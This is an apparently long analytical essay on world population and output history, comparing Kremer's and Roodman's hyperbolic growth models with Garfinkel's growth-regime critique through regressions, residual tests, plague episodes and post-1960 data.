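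The model fitted to data from a million years BC onward gives a 98% chance that output never takes off, and only one of 99 histories simulated from that date took off. With data from 10,000 BC onward, the preferred fit puts the chance of no takeoff below one in a billion. Whether civilization looks like a fluke or a near certainty thus depends on which data the model is fitted to. Roodman suggests that either humanity was lucky or the model leaves out something important, such as the Malthusian adjustment that kept early populations stable.

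### Which hypothesis each test rejects

| Test | Null hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kremer's slope | Growth is unrelated to population across the whole series | Rejects it |
| Kremer's Chow test at 1800 | One line fits both before and after | Doesn't reject it with the full sample; can reject it with data to 1960 |
| Roodman's test | Expected growth is the same from the first date to the last | Rejects it |
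| Garfinkel's regression, described below | Growth was constant up to 1700 | Doesn't reject it |

None of these tests uses a step change as its null hypothesis. Garfinkel notes this in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, where he says that Roodman mostly compares hyperbolic growth with constant growth, whereas his own comparison is with a one-off jump around the industrial revolution.

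Suppose the growth rate had been flat within each of three periods, at the average of Kremer's rates for that period: 0.002% a year before 5000 BC, 0.114% from then until 1800, and 1.22% since. Running his regression on these invented rates and his original population figures gives a slope of 0.39, with a standard error of 0.04 and an R-squared of 0.71. The test overwhelmingly rejects constant growth, even though population had no effect on growth within any period.

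### The argument over what the fit shows

Garfinkel concluded that Kremer's main regressions show only that population growth has increased, which everyone already knew. The invented staircase supports his conclusion with respect to the slope.

Roodman replied in the comments that a regression produces residuals as well as a slope. Any curve can be said to fit any history if every gap counts as error, so the test is whether the residuals look like random error. If a model has the wrong shape, the data stay above the fitted line for a long stretch and then below it. He pointed out that Kremer did check his residuals, and Garfinkel answered that he had criticized only the regressions, not those checks.

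Roodman's point also holds up when tested. The Durbin-Watson statistic measures how closely each residual resembles the one before it. It is near 2 when they are unrelated and falls towards 0 as neighbors become more alike. For the invented staircase it is 0.5, so the residuals would have revealed the steps. For the real data it is 1.10, or 0.84 with weights. The real history looks more like a line than the three steps do, but both values are below about 1.4, which with 37 points is normally a warning that the model is wrong. Kremer suggests a break in 200 BC as the cause. Allowing for that and for a break in 1970 raises the statistic to 1.73.

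Garfinkel also accepted Roodman's point that the question is whether B is above zero, not whether it equals 1. In his own regression, Garfinkel fitted growth = a × population^B to the data up to 1700 and found a range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. This range excludes the proportional case, B = 1, but includes both zero, which means constant growth, and 0.4, which would be enough for a singularity. So although B is not significantly above zero, the early data don't show whether growth was constant or hyperbolic.

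Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought this regression was a bad way to use the data because it depends heavily on noisy growth rates over short intervals. He preferred to compare growth over long periods. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it by 13,000, which nobody believes happened, so growth must have accelerated. The method is sound, but the result depends on the uncertain population figure for AD 1. If there were 300 million people then instead of Kremer's 170 million, the acceleration disappears. Christiano accepted in the same discussion that an error of this size is plausible.

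Christiano mainly argued that a model with three exponentials has more free parameters than a hyperbola, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He also thought the three-exponential model fits the data after 1500 terribly. Garfinkel replied that a transition between regimes could take a few centuries and need not look like a sum of exponentials, especially in a world total. Christiano answered that allowing more of this freedom makes the regime model predict less.

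The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) can quantify this by adding a penalty for each free parameter to a measure of how badly a model fits. A difference of 10 between two models is usually strong evidence for the one with the lower BIC. The table shows the BIC for models fitted to Kremer's 37 growth rates, with each rate weighted equally and each break date counted as a free parameter.

| Description of growth | Free numbers | R-squared | BIC |
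|---|---|---|---|
| Line rising with population | 2 | 0.92 | −125 |
| Three flat steps, breaks at 5000 BC and 1800 | 5 | 0.73 | −68 |
| Three flat steps, breaks wherever they fit best | 5 | 0.94 | −123 |
| Flat to 1700, rising steadily with the calendar to 1950, then flat | 6 | 0.97 | −149 |
| Line rising with population to 1950, then flat | 4 | 0.97 | −158 |

Christiano is right that steps at the textbook dates fit badly. Growth kept rising through the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, which a constant growth rate for the industrial era can't reproduce. Steps at the best-fitting dates fit almost exactly as well as the simple line, but those dates are 1875 and 1950. With equal weights, the rise in growth that came with farming is so small in percentage points that the best-fitting step model has no step for it.

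Garfinkel's slow transition does much better than the simple line, even after a penalty for its six free parameters. But most of its advantage comes from being flat after 1950. If the line is also allowed to level off after 1950, as Kremer's fuller model leads us to expect, it does better than the slow transition with fewer free parameters.

The winning line fits better overall entirely because of the years between 1700 and 1950. Before 1700, a constant growth rate leaves a third less squared error than that line does. The two sides are therefore partly arguing over which years count. Garfinkel holds that the early data are nearly all that matters for testing Kremer's theory, because every theory already includes a rise in growth around the industrial revolution. Roodman disagrees because the economic theory behind Kremer's model was originally about modern growth. Garfinkel has the better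 argument on the narrower question of whether one rule covers both periods, because a good fit after 1700 doesn't show that the curve also held before then.

The number of free parameters also matters less than Christiano suggests. Roodman's model has four, including the size of the shocks, while a model with three flat steps and a noise term has six. Good evidence from outside the series, such as when and where people began to farm, can easily outweigh a difference of two.

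### A procedure for fitting

1. Fit the whole series. Plot growth against the starting level, fit a line with equal weights, then fit it again with weights proportional to interval length. Report the intercept as well as the slope, and work out how much of the weight falls on the oldest few intervals.

2. Drop the modern points and refit. Remove the points after 1950 first, because falling birth rates affect them, then the industrial era, then the time before farming. Kremer's data give:

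| Intervals included | Points | Slope (standard error) | Intercept | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37 | 0.52 (0.03) | −0.002 | 0.92 |
| Starting before 1950 | 33 | 0.54 (0.03) | −0.019 | 0.92 |
| Starting before 1800 | 26 | 0.36 (0.08) | 0.016 | 0.44 |
| Starting before 1700 | 24 | 0.18 (0.09) | 0.040 | 0.15 |
| 5000 BC to 1700 | 20 | 0.11 (0.11) | 0.061 | 0.06 |

3. Compare the slopes. If one line held throughout, they should agree within their margins of error. Here the slope hardly changes without the postwar points but falls by two thirds without the points after 1700. Within the farming era it is indistinguishable from zero, which is what a growth regime implies, and it is almost four standard errors below the full-sample slope. Random errors of 10% in the population figures would lower it by only about 0.1. Much larger random errors would make the growth rates jump around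 more than they do. The caveat is that rules and round numbers produced many of the figures before 400 BC, so even a clear result describes the series better than it describes the past.

4. Allow for a curve. Replace the level with level^B and repeat step 2. A lower slope at small populations rules out one straight line, but a curve with a different B might still pass through both groups. If the range for B includes both 0 and 0.5, the data don't distinguish constant growth from a path to a singularity.

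5. List the residuals in date order and mark each one plus or minus. For the full-sample line, the ten intervals before 200 BC are all plus and the next six all minus. Altogether the signs form 12 unbroken runs, where random order would give about 19. So few runs would occur by chance only about once in a hundred times.

6. Fit a staircase to the same points, with the dates of the steps fixed in advance from other evidence such as archaeology. If its residuals show fewer long runs than those of the line, a high R-squared for the line is no reason to prefer it.

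## Reading plateaus, plagues and collapses

The residuals from Kremer's line are all positive before 200 BC and all negative from then until AD 1000. Most of both runs falls within a period of several thousand years when population multiplied but its growth rate showed no upward trend. Some later deviations coincide with known disasters, such as the Black Death and the fall of the Ming dynasty. Anyone who believes in one rising curve has to treat all these deviations as noise. Separate growth regimes could account for the long period without a trend as the normal pattern, but the disasters would still need explaining.

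### Two kinds of plateau

"Stagnation" can mean that a population stopped growing or that its growth rate stopped rising. The two look nothing alike on a growth-level plot.

When the level stalls, points cluster near zero growth. World population in Kremer's table is 190 million in AD 200 and 400 and 200 million in 600, so those four centuries produce two nearly overlapping points. A constant growth rate produces a horizontal row of points, which can be long. Between 4000 and 1000 BC, population rose from 7 to 50 million while growth stayed between 0.062% and 0.069% a year.

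A stall at one population level is consistent with a single rising curve, since a war or an epidemic can cancel a century's growth at any size. A growth rate that stays flat over a long run of population doublings is much harder to reconcile with the curve, because growth should have sped up with each doubling. Bad luck would have had to worsen steadily, at just the right pace, to offset that acceleration.

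### The flat run after 4000 BC

The last column gives growth on a line through the origin with Kremer's slope of 0.524 percentage points per billion people.

| Interval starting | Population (millions) | Observed growth | Growth on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.069% | 0.004% |
| 2000 BC | 27 | 0.062% | 0.014% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.139% | 0.026% |
| 500 BC | 100 | 0.135% | 0.052% |
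| 200 BC | 150 | 0.062% | 0.079% |
| AD 200 | 190 | 0 | 0.100% |
| AD 600 | 200 | 0.048% | 0.105% |

Population rose 29-fold between 4000 BC and AD 600, and its growth rate was slightly lower at the end than at the start. A line fitted to all ten intervals that begin in this period has a slope of −0.28, with a standard error of 0.16. This slope is almost five standard errors below Kremer's and hard to distinguish from zero, especially since random errors in the population figures bias such slopes downward.

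Kremer replies that one should look at periods long enough for the fluctuations to average out, and his own averages, in the first row below, double after AD 1. But the result depends on where the early period starts:

| Start of early period | Average growth to AD 1 | Average growth, AD 1–1600 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 0.037% | 0.073% |
| 5000 BC | 0.071% | 0.073% |
| 4000 BC | 0.080% | 0.073% |
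| 1000 BC | 0.122% | 0.073% |

Kremer's early average combines six thousand years of growth at about 0.009% with four thousand at 0.080%, so all of the acceleration he points to had happened by 4000 BC.

A defender of the single curve can fairly object that 4000 BC is a convenient starting point because it leaves out the speed-up in growth just before it. But that speed-up fits a smooth curve poorly. Between the intervals that begin in 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, the growth rate rose 15-fold while population rose by only three quarters, which gives a log-log slope of about 4.9. With B equal to 1, the growth rate would also have risen by three quarters. On these numbers, the speed-up that supports the long-run average looks more like a sudden jump than a gradual acceleration.

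Kremer's unweighted fit suggests a higher intercept before 200 BC. As another possible explanation, he wonders whether people were then still settling new land, which would let them multiply at any population size. Adding 0.065 percentage points to the line before that date works quite well, giving growth rates of 0.069% at 7 million people and 0.117% at 100 million. But the date is close to the point where McEvedy and Jones switch from round doublings to adding up country estimates, so the break may lie in their method. Kremer also says the break may be due to chance.

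The flat run fits the regime reading more easily, since its average growth of 0.073% is close to the 0.08% of Hanson's farming mode. In a preliminary draft, *Population and Technology*, Birchenall (2007) found that three constant rates fit the ecologist Edward Deevey's population figures remarkably well: 0.0004% a year until 10,000 years ago, 0.05% until 300 years ago and 0.7% since. He also found that the evidence for hyperbolic growth depends heavily on the modern points. But a constant rate fits the flat run's average better than its details. Growth was about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 200 BC and 0.04% over the following eight centuries, so the regime reading also has to include large, long-lasting shocks.

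If the early figures are roughly right, the flat run is too much of the record to dismiss as an interruption. Christiano argued in the discussion of Garfinkel's paper that the years before 10,000 BC, the years from then to 1500 and the years since should count about equally in comparing the two readings. Counting doublings of output in Roodman's series gives the three periods nearly equal weight, with five, seven and eight doublings respectively. The flat run contains five of those twenty doublings. But the early figures may well be wrong, in which case neither side can use them.

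### Three paths after a plague

A sudden loss of people is a better test in principle, because it changes population quickly rather than over thousands of years. For example, a plague could quickly kill a quarter of the people in a world of 400 million that had been growing by 0.1% a year.

In a one-variable hyperbolic model, the growth rate depends only on the current population. If B equals 1 and a collapse cuts the population from 400 million to 300 million, the growth rate drops to 0.075%, the same as when the world first reached 300 million. Population then follows the same curve again and takes 333 years to return to 400 million. The singularity, which was 1,000 years away just before the collapse, is 1,333 years away just after it.

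Under a growth regime, population growth returns to 0.1% a year as soon as the plague ends. Population takes 288 years to regain its pre-plague level, and it stays a quarter below the path it would otherwise have followed.

Malthusian adjustment gives a faster recovery, in three steps:

1. The survivors keep the land and the technology. If land's share of output is one third, as in Kremer's generous estimate, income per person rises by a factor of (4/3)^(1/3), or about 10%.
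2. Higher income raises births or lowers deaths, so population grows faster than before the plague.
3. As numbers recover, income falls back and growth slows towards the rate that improving technology can support.

The size of the growth overshoot depends on how strongly families respond to income. The table assumes that half of the shortfall closes every century and that technology keeps supporting growth of 0.1% a year.

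| Account | Growth in first century after | Growth in second century after | Population after 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, one variable | 0.08% | 0.08% | 353 million |
| Constant regime | 0.10% | 0.10% | 366 million |
| Malthusian adjustment | 0.24% | 0.17% | 455 million |

Without the plague, population would have reached 489 million under the regime and 500 million on the hyperbola. With Malthusian adjustment, population returns to 400 million in about 120 years. Fewer people might also invent less, which would slightly lower the figures in the last row.

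The Malthusian points form a clockwise loop when joined in date order. They drop below zero during the plague, jump to the upper left when the smaller population grows unusually fast, and then drift right and down towards their old course. The one-variable model has no such loop because it allows only one expected growth rate at each population size.

Kremer's fuller model includes the loop. He plots income against population and shows that from any starting point the economy ends up in a region where both rise. A society with few people and high income reaches that region through rapid population growth while its income falls. His regressions leave this out because they use population as a proxy for technology. The two normally move together, but after a plague, population understates what the survivors know.

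Unlike a plague, a collapse can also make the survivors less productive, for example if war destroys irrigation works or a state that kept trade routes safe. Roodman noted in the comments on Garfinkel's paper that economists usually count institutions as part of technology. With a land share of one third, losing 9% of technology cuts the population the land can support by a quarter. Population then shrinks until income is back at subsistence, and there is no surplus to drive a rebound. The one-variable model, in which fewer people means less technology, describes such a collapse better than a plague.

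Technology can disappear. Kremer cites Tasmania, where people lost the ability to make bone tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia. He thinks such losses matter little for the world as a whole, which seems right for inventions but less obvious for institutions.

### The same population twice

World population passed through nearly the same size before and after each of two reversals, which allows a direct comparison. The last column again uses the line through the origin.

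| Interval | Population at start (millions) | Observed growth | Growth on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1200–1300, Mongol invasions | 360 | 0 | 0.19% |
| 1300–1400, Black Death | 360 | −0.03% | 0.19% |
| 1400–1500 | 350 | 0.19% | 0.18% |
| 1600–1650, Thirty Years' War and Ming collapse | 545 | 0 | 0.29% |
| 1650–1700 | 545 | 0.23% | 0.29% |

Growth was about 0.2 percentage points higher after each reversal than during it, although the population was nearly the same. Population size alone therefore did not determine the growth rate from one century to the next. This is compatible with all three accounts, since each allows for shocks.

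Whether growth overshot depends on the baseline. Growth did not overshoot Kremer's line, since it only returned to the line after 1400 and stayed below it after 1650. But the industrial era largely determines that line's slope. Growth averaged 0.078% a year between 4000 BC and 1700, and after both reversals it was two and a half to three times that rate, which looks like a Malthusian rebound.

A rebound should also slow as population returns to its earlier level. By 1500 the world had 425 million people, well above the level before the Black Death, yet growth rose to 0.25% in the sixteenth century. Growth also kept rising after 1700. So Malthusian recovery can't fully explain either episode. Either growth was following the rising curve or something new was raising it. Garfinkel mentions one possible new cause, the arrival of maize, potatoes and other American crops in the Old World after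 1492. Many people regard these crops as a major cause of the Old World's later population surge.

The world totals also combine regions whose populations were moving in different directions. Kremer reports that China's population fell from 115 million in 1200 to 86 million in 1300. World population was 360 million at both dates, so the population outside China grew from 245 to 274 million, or 0.11% a year. In the first half of the seventeenth century, China's population fell from 160 to 140 million while the rest of the world's rose from 385 to 405 million, or 0.10% a year, despite a devastating war in central Europe. The zeros on the world plot therefore reflect collapses in China offset by fairly ordinary growth elsewhere.

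These two rates fit Kremer's account poorly. If ideas spread through the whole world, growth outside China should have been near the line's 0.19% in the thirteenth century and 0.29% in the early seventeenth. It was much lower, and it didn't rise between the two periods although world population had grown by half. The regime reading fits better, but Europe's own losses lowered the second rate, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

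Two before-and-after pairs are too few to decide between the accounts, and each mixes disasters that mainly killed people with others that also wrecked states. Measurement error could also produce the same pattern as a plague, because a single population figure set too low creates a false fall followed by a false recovery. Raising the 1400 figure by 12% would make growth equal in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, and raising the 1650 figure by only 6% would equalize growth before and after that date. The HYDE database's uncertainty ranges are much wider than either change. The Black Death certainly happened, but the size of the rebound in the world total could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

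### Why incomes fall after the Black Death in Roodman's series

If the Malthusian account is right, income per person should have risen after the plague. In Roodman's world series it falls slightly, but only because he filled in the missing incomes by making them rise and fall with population.

His French series, which draws on historical wages and prices, goes the other way:

| Year | World population (millions) | French income per person (2011 dollars) |
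|---|---|---|
| 1300 | 360 | 1,469 |
| 1400 | 350 | 1,853 |
| 1500 | 438 | 1,748 |
| 1600 | 556 | 1,661 |

French income rose by 26% across the Black Death and then fell for two centuries as the population recovered, as the Malthusian account predicts. But if France lost a third of its people, which is Kremer's figure for Europe, a land share of one third would raise income by only about 14%. Perhaps France lost more people, land's share was larger, or something else improved at the same time. Data from one country can't establish the world average, but they are better evidence about the plague than an imputed value.

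The imputation rule also distorts the output plot. When only the number of workers changes and land's share is one third, output should change by about two thirds as much as population in percentage terms. In Roodman's series between 1000 and 1500, output changes about 1.6 times as much as population. The rule exaggerates both the fall in output and the recovery, and it prevents income and population from moving in opposite directions. The population plot is therefore better for studying plagues.

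### What Chinese censuses could add

A single country with frequent population counts could supply more reversals, and China has the longest run of counts. *Fact or Fiction?* (Deng 2003) lists 104 official censuses between AD 2 and 1911, or about one every 15 years if three long gaps are left out. After each collapse, one could find when the population regained an earlier size, compare the growth rates at the two dates, and check whether any overshoot faded.

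The Chinese figures behind Kremer's table are much less detailed. Deng complains that the demographer John Durand kept only about two dozen of the census figures and that McEvedy and Jones smoothed the curve even more heavily. In his view, they replaced real, violent swings with guesswork. If he is right, the world plot understates how much population fluctuated. Every account would then need bigger shocks, and the points would look neat partly because the compilers smoothed the data.

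Deng defends the censuses, arguing that officials who could measure and grade farmland could certainly count people, and that village wardens had a standing duty to register taxpayers. The historian John Fairbank thought the totals were often quotas or figures copied from earlier records. A tax register can also shrink because the state has lost track of people who are still alive. After 1350, the official numbers and modern estimates differ by as much as 200 million people.

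The census counts are weakest in the periods that matter most for this test. The censuses stop from 157 to 263, from 370 to 464 and from 847 to 959, and Deng attributes these breaks to political turmoil. He also accepts that some of the figures for about 1650 to 1750, when one would look for a rebound from the Ming collapse, are inconsistent.

So far the Chinese data have not settled the argument. On the smoothed figures, Kremer found that growth rose significantly with population by 1750, before industry had affected China, but population accounted for only 30% of the variation in its growth rate, compared with 92% for the world. Christiano considered China the only one of Garfinkel's datasets that could count as evidence by itself, and thought that continuous acceleration with a reasonable amount of noise would fit it well. Garfinkel recalled from one economic history of China that much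 of its growth between 200 and 1800 came from new crops, reclaimed land and wider markets, and comparatively little from better machines or methods. Growth from faster-ripening rice or drained marshes can feed many more people, but it comes in bursts because it ends once farmers have planted or drained all the suitable land.

### Booms and busts in the radiocarbon record

Archaeologists can track populations much further back by counting radiocarbon-dated remains, such as charcoal and bones, from each period, since more people usually leave more remains. Many of the resulting regional curves rise steeply for a while and then level off or fall.

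On a growth-level plot, such a boom and bust slopes downward, with fast growth while the region has few people and little or no growth once it has many. This is the logistic pattern, in which a population grows until it reaches the limit that a new way of life can support. The world total can still grow steadily if different regions boom at different times, so a smooth world series may be an average of very uneven regional histories. For example, if a fifth of the world's people live in regions that grow by 0.35% a year and the rest don't grow at all, the world grows by 0.07%, about the rate of the flat run.

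Garfinkel gathered several of these studies for *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and noted that they usually link the boom to the start of intensive farming in the region. That would favor the idea of distinct growth regimes, with each region switching to faster growth when its way of life changed. Roodman called this his favorite part of the paper and found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes.

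Christiano wasn't persuaded. He had fitted curves to random growth models and found that individual runs often look like two separate exponentials even when nothing in the underlying process changes. He also asked whether researchers had dated intensive farming independently or placed it where the curve turned upward. Garfinkel didn't know. This is a serious gap, because researchers can't use the date of intensive farming to explain the upturn if they inferred that date from the upturn.

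The number of dated objects may also be a poor measure of population. People who settle in villages may leave more durable remains per person than people who move around, so the count could jump even if the population did not. Garfinkel gave roughly a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are nearly useless for deciding which reading is correct. Birchenall cites archaeologists who think their methods are better at finding population explosions than crashes, although local extinction followed by resettlement was common among hunter-gatherers. The difficulty of detecting crashes may be one reason every interval without growth in Kremer's table comes after AD 200. Another is that most of his earlier intervals last several centuries or more, long enough to hide a plague and the recovery from it.

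A useful regional test would first use seeds, animal bones or tools to date the transition to farming, and only then check the population curve for a change in growth at that date. It would also need an estimate of how many remains each way of life leaves behind.

### Separate hyperbolas

Nielsen's description of growth as separate hyperbolas is a middle position between one rising curve and a series of flat steps. In his two-line fit, he treats everything after AD 500 as one period, but he split that period between 1200 and 1400 after looking more closely at the later data.

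| Stretch | Slope (percentage points per billion people) | Growth at start | Growth at end | Date of infinite population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–500 BC | 2.21 | 0.01% | 0.25% | 103 BC |
| AD 500–1200 | 0.34 | 0.07% | 0.12% | 2013 |
| AD 1400–1950 | 0.45 | 0.16% | 1.14% | 2037 |

The last column, which follows from his constants, shows how badly the first line failed. A forecaster who trusted that line in 500 BC would have expected the population to become infinite within four centuries.

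Nielsen emphasizes that growth was hyperbolic for about 89% of the last 12,000 years, but the remaining 11% includes the change that most needs explaining, the drop from the first line to the second. In Kremer's model, the slope is research productivity per person divided by land's share of output, so a drop from 2.21 to 0.34 would mean that people became about six times less inventive, and the model doesn't explain why they would.

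His account of the Middle Ages is more interesting. He counts five disasters between 1260 and 1369, which together killed about 89 million people on his figures:

| Disaster | Deaths (millions) |
|---|---|
| Mongol conquest | 40 |
| Great European Famine | 7.5 |
| Famine in China, 1333–1348 | 9 |
| Black Death | 25 |
| Fall of the Yuan dynasty | 7.5 |

After the crisis, population settled on a line about 30% steeper than before. Nielsen suggests that people responded to the crisis by having more children. This could explain a few generations of fast growth, but the steeper line lasts until 1950. If half of the remaining shortfall closed every century, only about 2% of it would be left after 550 years. If the steeper line is real, something other than recovery must have kept growth higher.

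Nielsen also argues that if populations had stagnated, the data should show random ups and downs, so a smooth series is evidence against stagnation. This would be a good argument if the series came from frequent, independent counts, but the early estimates are centuries apart, many are guesses, and Deng accuses compilers of smoothing away such ups and downs in China.

### Irregular growth under a ceiling

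Garfinkel prefers a much looser alternative to hyperbolic growth. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he suggested that growth in each era was messy and hard to describe, but that some rough upper limit kept it from going very high. He thought the limit in the farming era came partly from energy. People got nearly all their energy from plants, which they ate, burned or fed to animals, so energy per person could rise only so far.

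On the plot, this puts the points below a horizontal line, but they need not cluster around any particular rate. Kremer's data are compatible with a ceiling of 0.25% a year for all 24 intervals that begin before 1700. Below that ceiling, growth seems to come in waves. It falls to zero at 190 million people in AD 200, at 360 million in 1200 and at 545 million in 1600, recovering in between. Anton Howes, an economic historian who joined the discussion, described a process that could produce such waves. He wrote that each new technology or institution raises output by a limited amount as people adopt it, and then its effect runs out. Growth therefore looks exponential when improvements come close together and stagnant when they are far apart.

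A model this loose is especially open to Christiano's complaint that more flexible models predict less. He wrote that one is left in the end with "sometimes acceleration happens, maybe it will happen soon?" Garfinkel more or less agreed, and answered that ignorance may be the correct position. But if the model predicts so little, a good fit is only weak evidence for the ceiling, particularly when someone has set its height by looking at the same points.

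The idea's one testable part is that the highest points shouldn't climb as population grows. They don't when growth is averaged over periods of 500 years, since the fastest growth before 1700 is the 0.14% of 1000–500 BC and no later period before 1700 exceeds about 0.11%. The upper edge of the farming era is therefore flat or falling, as the ceiling requires. The plotted peaks do rise, from 0.14% at 50 million people to 0.25% at 425 million, but the first is an average over 500 years and the second over only 100, and shorter intervals produce more extreme values. The weak point in this comparison is the 0.14% figure, which McEvedy and Jones got by supposing that population doubled in 500 years.

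## Reading the jump after 1700 and the levelling off after 1960

In Kremer's table, population grows by at most 0.25% a year in every interval that begins before 1700 and faster than that in every later interval. By the 1960s world output was growing by almost 5% a year. Growth then slowed, even though output rose almost ninefold between 1960 and 2019. Anyone who believes in one rising curve has to explain both why growth rose so steeply and why it then stopped rising.

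### World output since 1600

The points below come from Roodman's output series. Typical output is the geometric mean of the start and end levels, in trillions of 1990 dollars. Output growth is the sum of population growth and growth in income per person, apart from rounding. The last column gives the growth rate at that output level on his preferred curve (B = 0.55), without random shocks.

| Period | Typical output | Output growth | Population growth | Income growth per person | Roodman's curve |
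|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600–1700 | 0.37 | 0.13% | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.54 | 0.52% | 0.46% | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.91 | 0.84% | 0.41% | 0.43% | 0.6% |
| 1870–1913 | 1.8 | 2.1% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| 1913–1950 | 3.8 | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| 1950–1960 | 6.7 | 4.6% | 1.9% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| 1960–1970 | 10.8 | 4.9% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 1970–1980 | 16.6 | 3.8% | 1.8% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
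| 1980–1990 | 23.3 | 3.0% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| 1990–2000 | 31.6 | 3.0% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| 2000–2010 | 44.5 | 3.8% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| 2010–2019 | 62.9 | 3.5% | 1.1% | 2.4% | 6.5% |

The jump after 1700 happened in two stages. Until 1820 it came almost entirely from faster population growth, and income per person hardly changed. Growth in income per person sped up after 1820, and by 1870–1913 it contributed more to output growth than population growth did.

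The two stages probably have different explanations. Garfinkel pointed out in the discussion of his paper that coal mattered little before the nineteenth century, so fossil fuels can't explain the earlier stage. He attributed that stage largely to American crops and wider trade. For the later stage, he summarized the economic historian Robert Allen's account, in which a trade boom made English wages unusually high. England also had very cheap coal, so it was profitable to invent coal-powered machines that replaced workers. Invention then kept growth going after a boom based on trade alone would have faded.

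This tipping-point account fits the regime reading. Christiano replied that if growth had already sped up greatly before the tipping point, that earlier acceleration is most of what a forecaster wants to know. The table partly supports him, since output growth had already quadrupled by 1700–1820, but that increase is measured from a very low seventeenth-century rate.

### Is the rise too steep for one curve?

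Between the seventeenth century and 1870–1913, typical output rose 4.7-fold and its growth rate rose 17-fold. With a B of 0.55, the growth rate would have risen only 2.4-fold, and even under the proportional rule it would have risen only 4.7-fold. Some of the excess arises because the fall of the Ming dynasty and the Thirty Years' War held growth down in the seventeenth century. But starting from the 1500–1700 average of 0.19% a year, growth still rises 11-fold while output rises 5.4-fold, which is a log-log slope of 1.4.

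Over longer stretches the slope varies a great deal:

| From | To | Log-log slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC–AD 1 | 1500–1700 | 0.46 |
| 1500–1700 | 1960s | 0.94 |
| 1960s | 2010–2019 | −0.19 |

A single power law would give the same slope in every row. The slopes differ, so the B of 0.55 is a compromise between a steep middle and flatter ends. The top row is the least reliable, because the early output figures are mostly population figures multiplied by an assumed income per person. The other two rows use much better data, and no reasonable correction would make their slopes equal.

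Roodman tested for a break more formally. He fitted his model to the data up to 1700 and simulated many paths from there to 1820. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of these paths. The two-sided p-value is about 0.1, which is weak evidence on its own. But he repeated the test for later dates, each time using only the earlier data, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. The 1913 result is striking because the fit already included a century and a half of faster growth.

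If the model were right, three consecutive percentiles above the 90th, among the 14 Roodman calculated, would occur about once in a hundred tries. He concludes that nineteenth-century economic growth broke with the past. This conclusion carries extra weight because he was testing whether the industrial revolution could be noise around a single curve, and his own model suggests that it can't.

### When a small region drives the total

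Christiano suggested that continuous growth could still look like a jump in the world total. A region that outpaces the rest barely affects the total until it is large, and by then it is growing much faster than the world used to. Its growth may have been speeding up gradually all along.

Roodman's series for France, which he uses as a stand-in for the leading economies, offers a partial check. French income per person was $1,867 in 1820 (in 2011 dollars), almost the same as in 1400. It then grew by 1.0% a year until 1870, more than twice as fast as income in the world as a whole. So some countries pulled ahead, as Christiano's explanation requires. But French growth also seems to have sped up abruptly, since it had averaged only 0.05% a year between 1700 and 1820.

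That doesn't refute him, because income per person can bend sharply even when technology improves smoothly. In Kremer's fuller model, income per person does this once population can no longer keep up with technology. A proper test would need the total output of the leading regions, at short intervals, from about 1600.

Kremer suggests that research became more productive around 1800, either because social and economic changes may have made each person more inventive or because a group of related inventions may have come within reach together. On the plot, a lasting rise in inventiveness would move the points to a steeper line through the origin. A group of related inventions would raise growth only until inventors had made them all.

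The slope of his population data roughly doubles after 1800, so the first version implies that people became about twice as inventive. This is plausible, but it gives up part of the original claim, because growth would still depend on population within each period but something outside the model would cause the change between periods. Christiano's explanation needs no such change, but it needs regional data that nobody in the discussion had.

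### Output growth since 1960

Output rose 6.4-fold between 1960 and 2010. With a B of 0.55, growth in the 2010s should have been 2.8 times as fast as in the 1960s, or almost 14% a year, but it was 3.5%.

Part of that gap comes from starting with an exceptional decade. In the 1960s, growth was twice the rate on Roodman's curve, and in the 2010s it was about half. Measured against the curve, then, recent growth is too slow by a factor of about two instead of four. Averaging over longer periods removes the decline altogether:

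| Period | Output growth |
|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% |
| 1913–1970 | 2.8% |
| 1970–2019 | 3.4% |

The middle period includes two world wars and a depression, which makes the last period look better by comparison. Even so, it is an exaggeration to say that acceleration ended in 1960, because the log-log slope from the first of these periods to the last is still positive, at about 0.17, though far below 0.55.

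In the same exercise that put the nineteenth century so high, Roodman found low percentiles for all four dates from 1990 on. He describes recent growth as both slower and steadier than his model predicts. The steadiness is the larger misfit. At the output level of 2010, his preferred fit implies random shocks of about nine percentage points a year. Over nine years these would average out to about three points, so growth of 3.5% where the curve gives 6.5% is too low by only one typical nine-year average shock. But yearly growth stayed between 2.9% and 4.2% from 2010 to 2019, which would be extremely unlikely if yearly shocks were that large. The problem may be the form Roodman chose for the shocks rather than the rising curve.

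Growth slowed more in rich countries than in the world as a whole. From 2000 to 2019, income per person grew by 2.5% a year worldwide and by 0.7% a year in France. Poorer countries such as China were catching up, and Roodman notes that this catch-up growth is limited. The effect Christiano described for the nineteenth century occurred again, this time with fast growth in countries that were behind.

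### The demographic transition on the plot

The turn is much clearer for population. Growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since more than halved. The figures up to 2019 are Roodman's, and the last row uses the United Nations projections published in 2024. The last column gives the growth rate implied by the line Kremer fitted to data ending in 1990.

| Interval | Population at start (billions) | Growth | Kremer's line |
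|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 3.0 | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| 1970–1980 | 3.7 | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| 1980–1990 | 4.4 | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| 1990–2000 | 5.3 | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| 2000–2010 | 6.1 | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.9 | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| 2026 | 8.3 | 0.8% | 4.3% |

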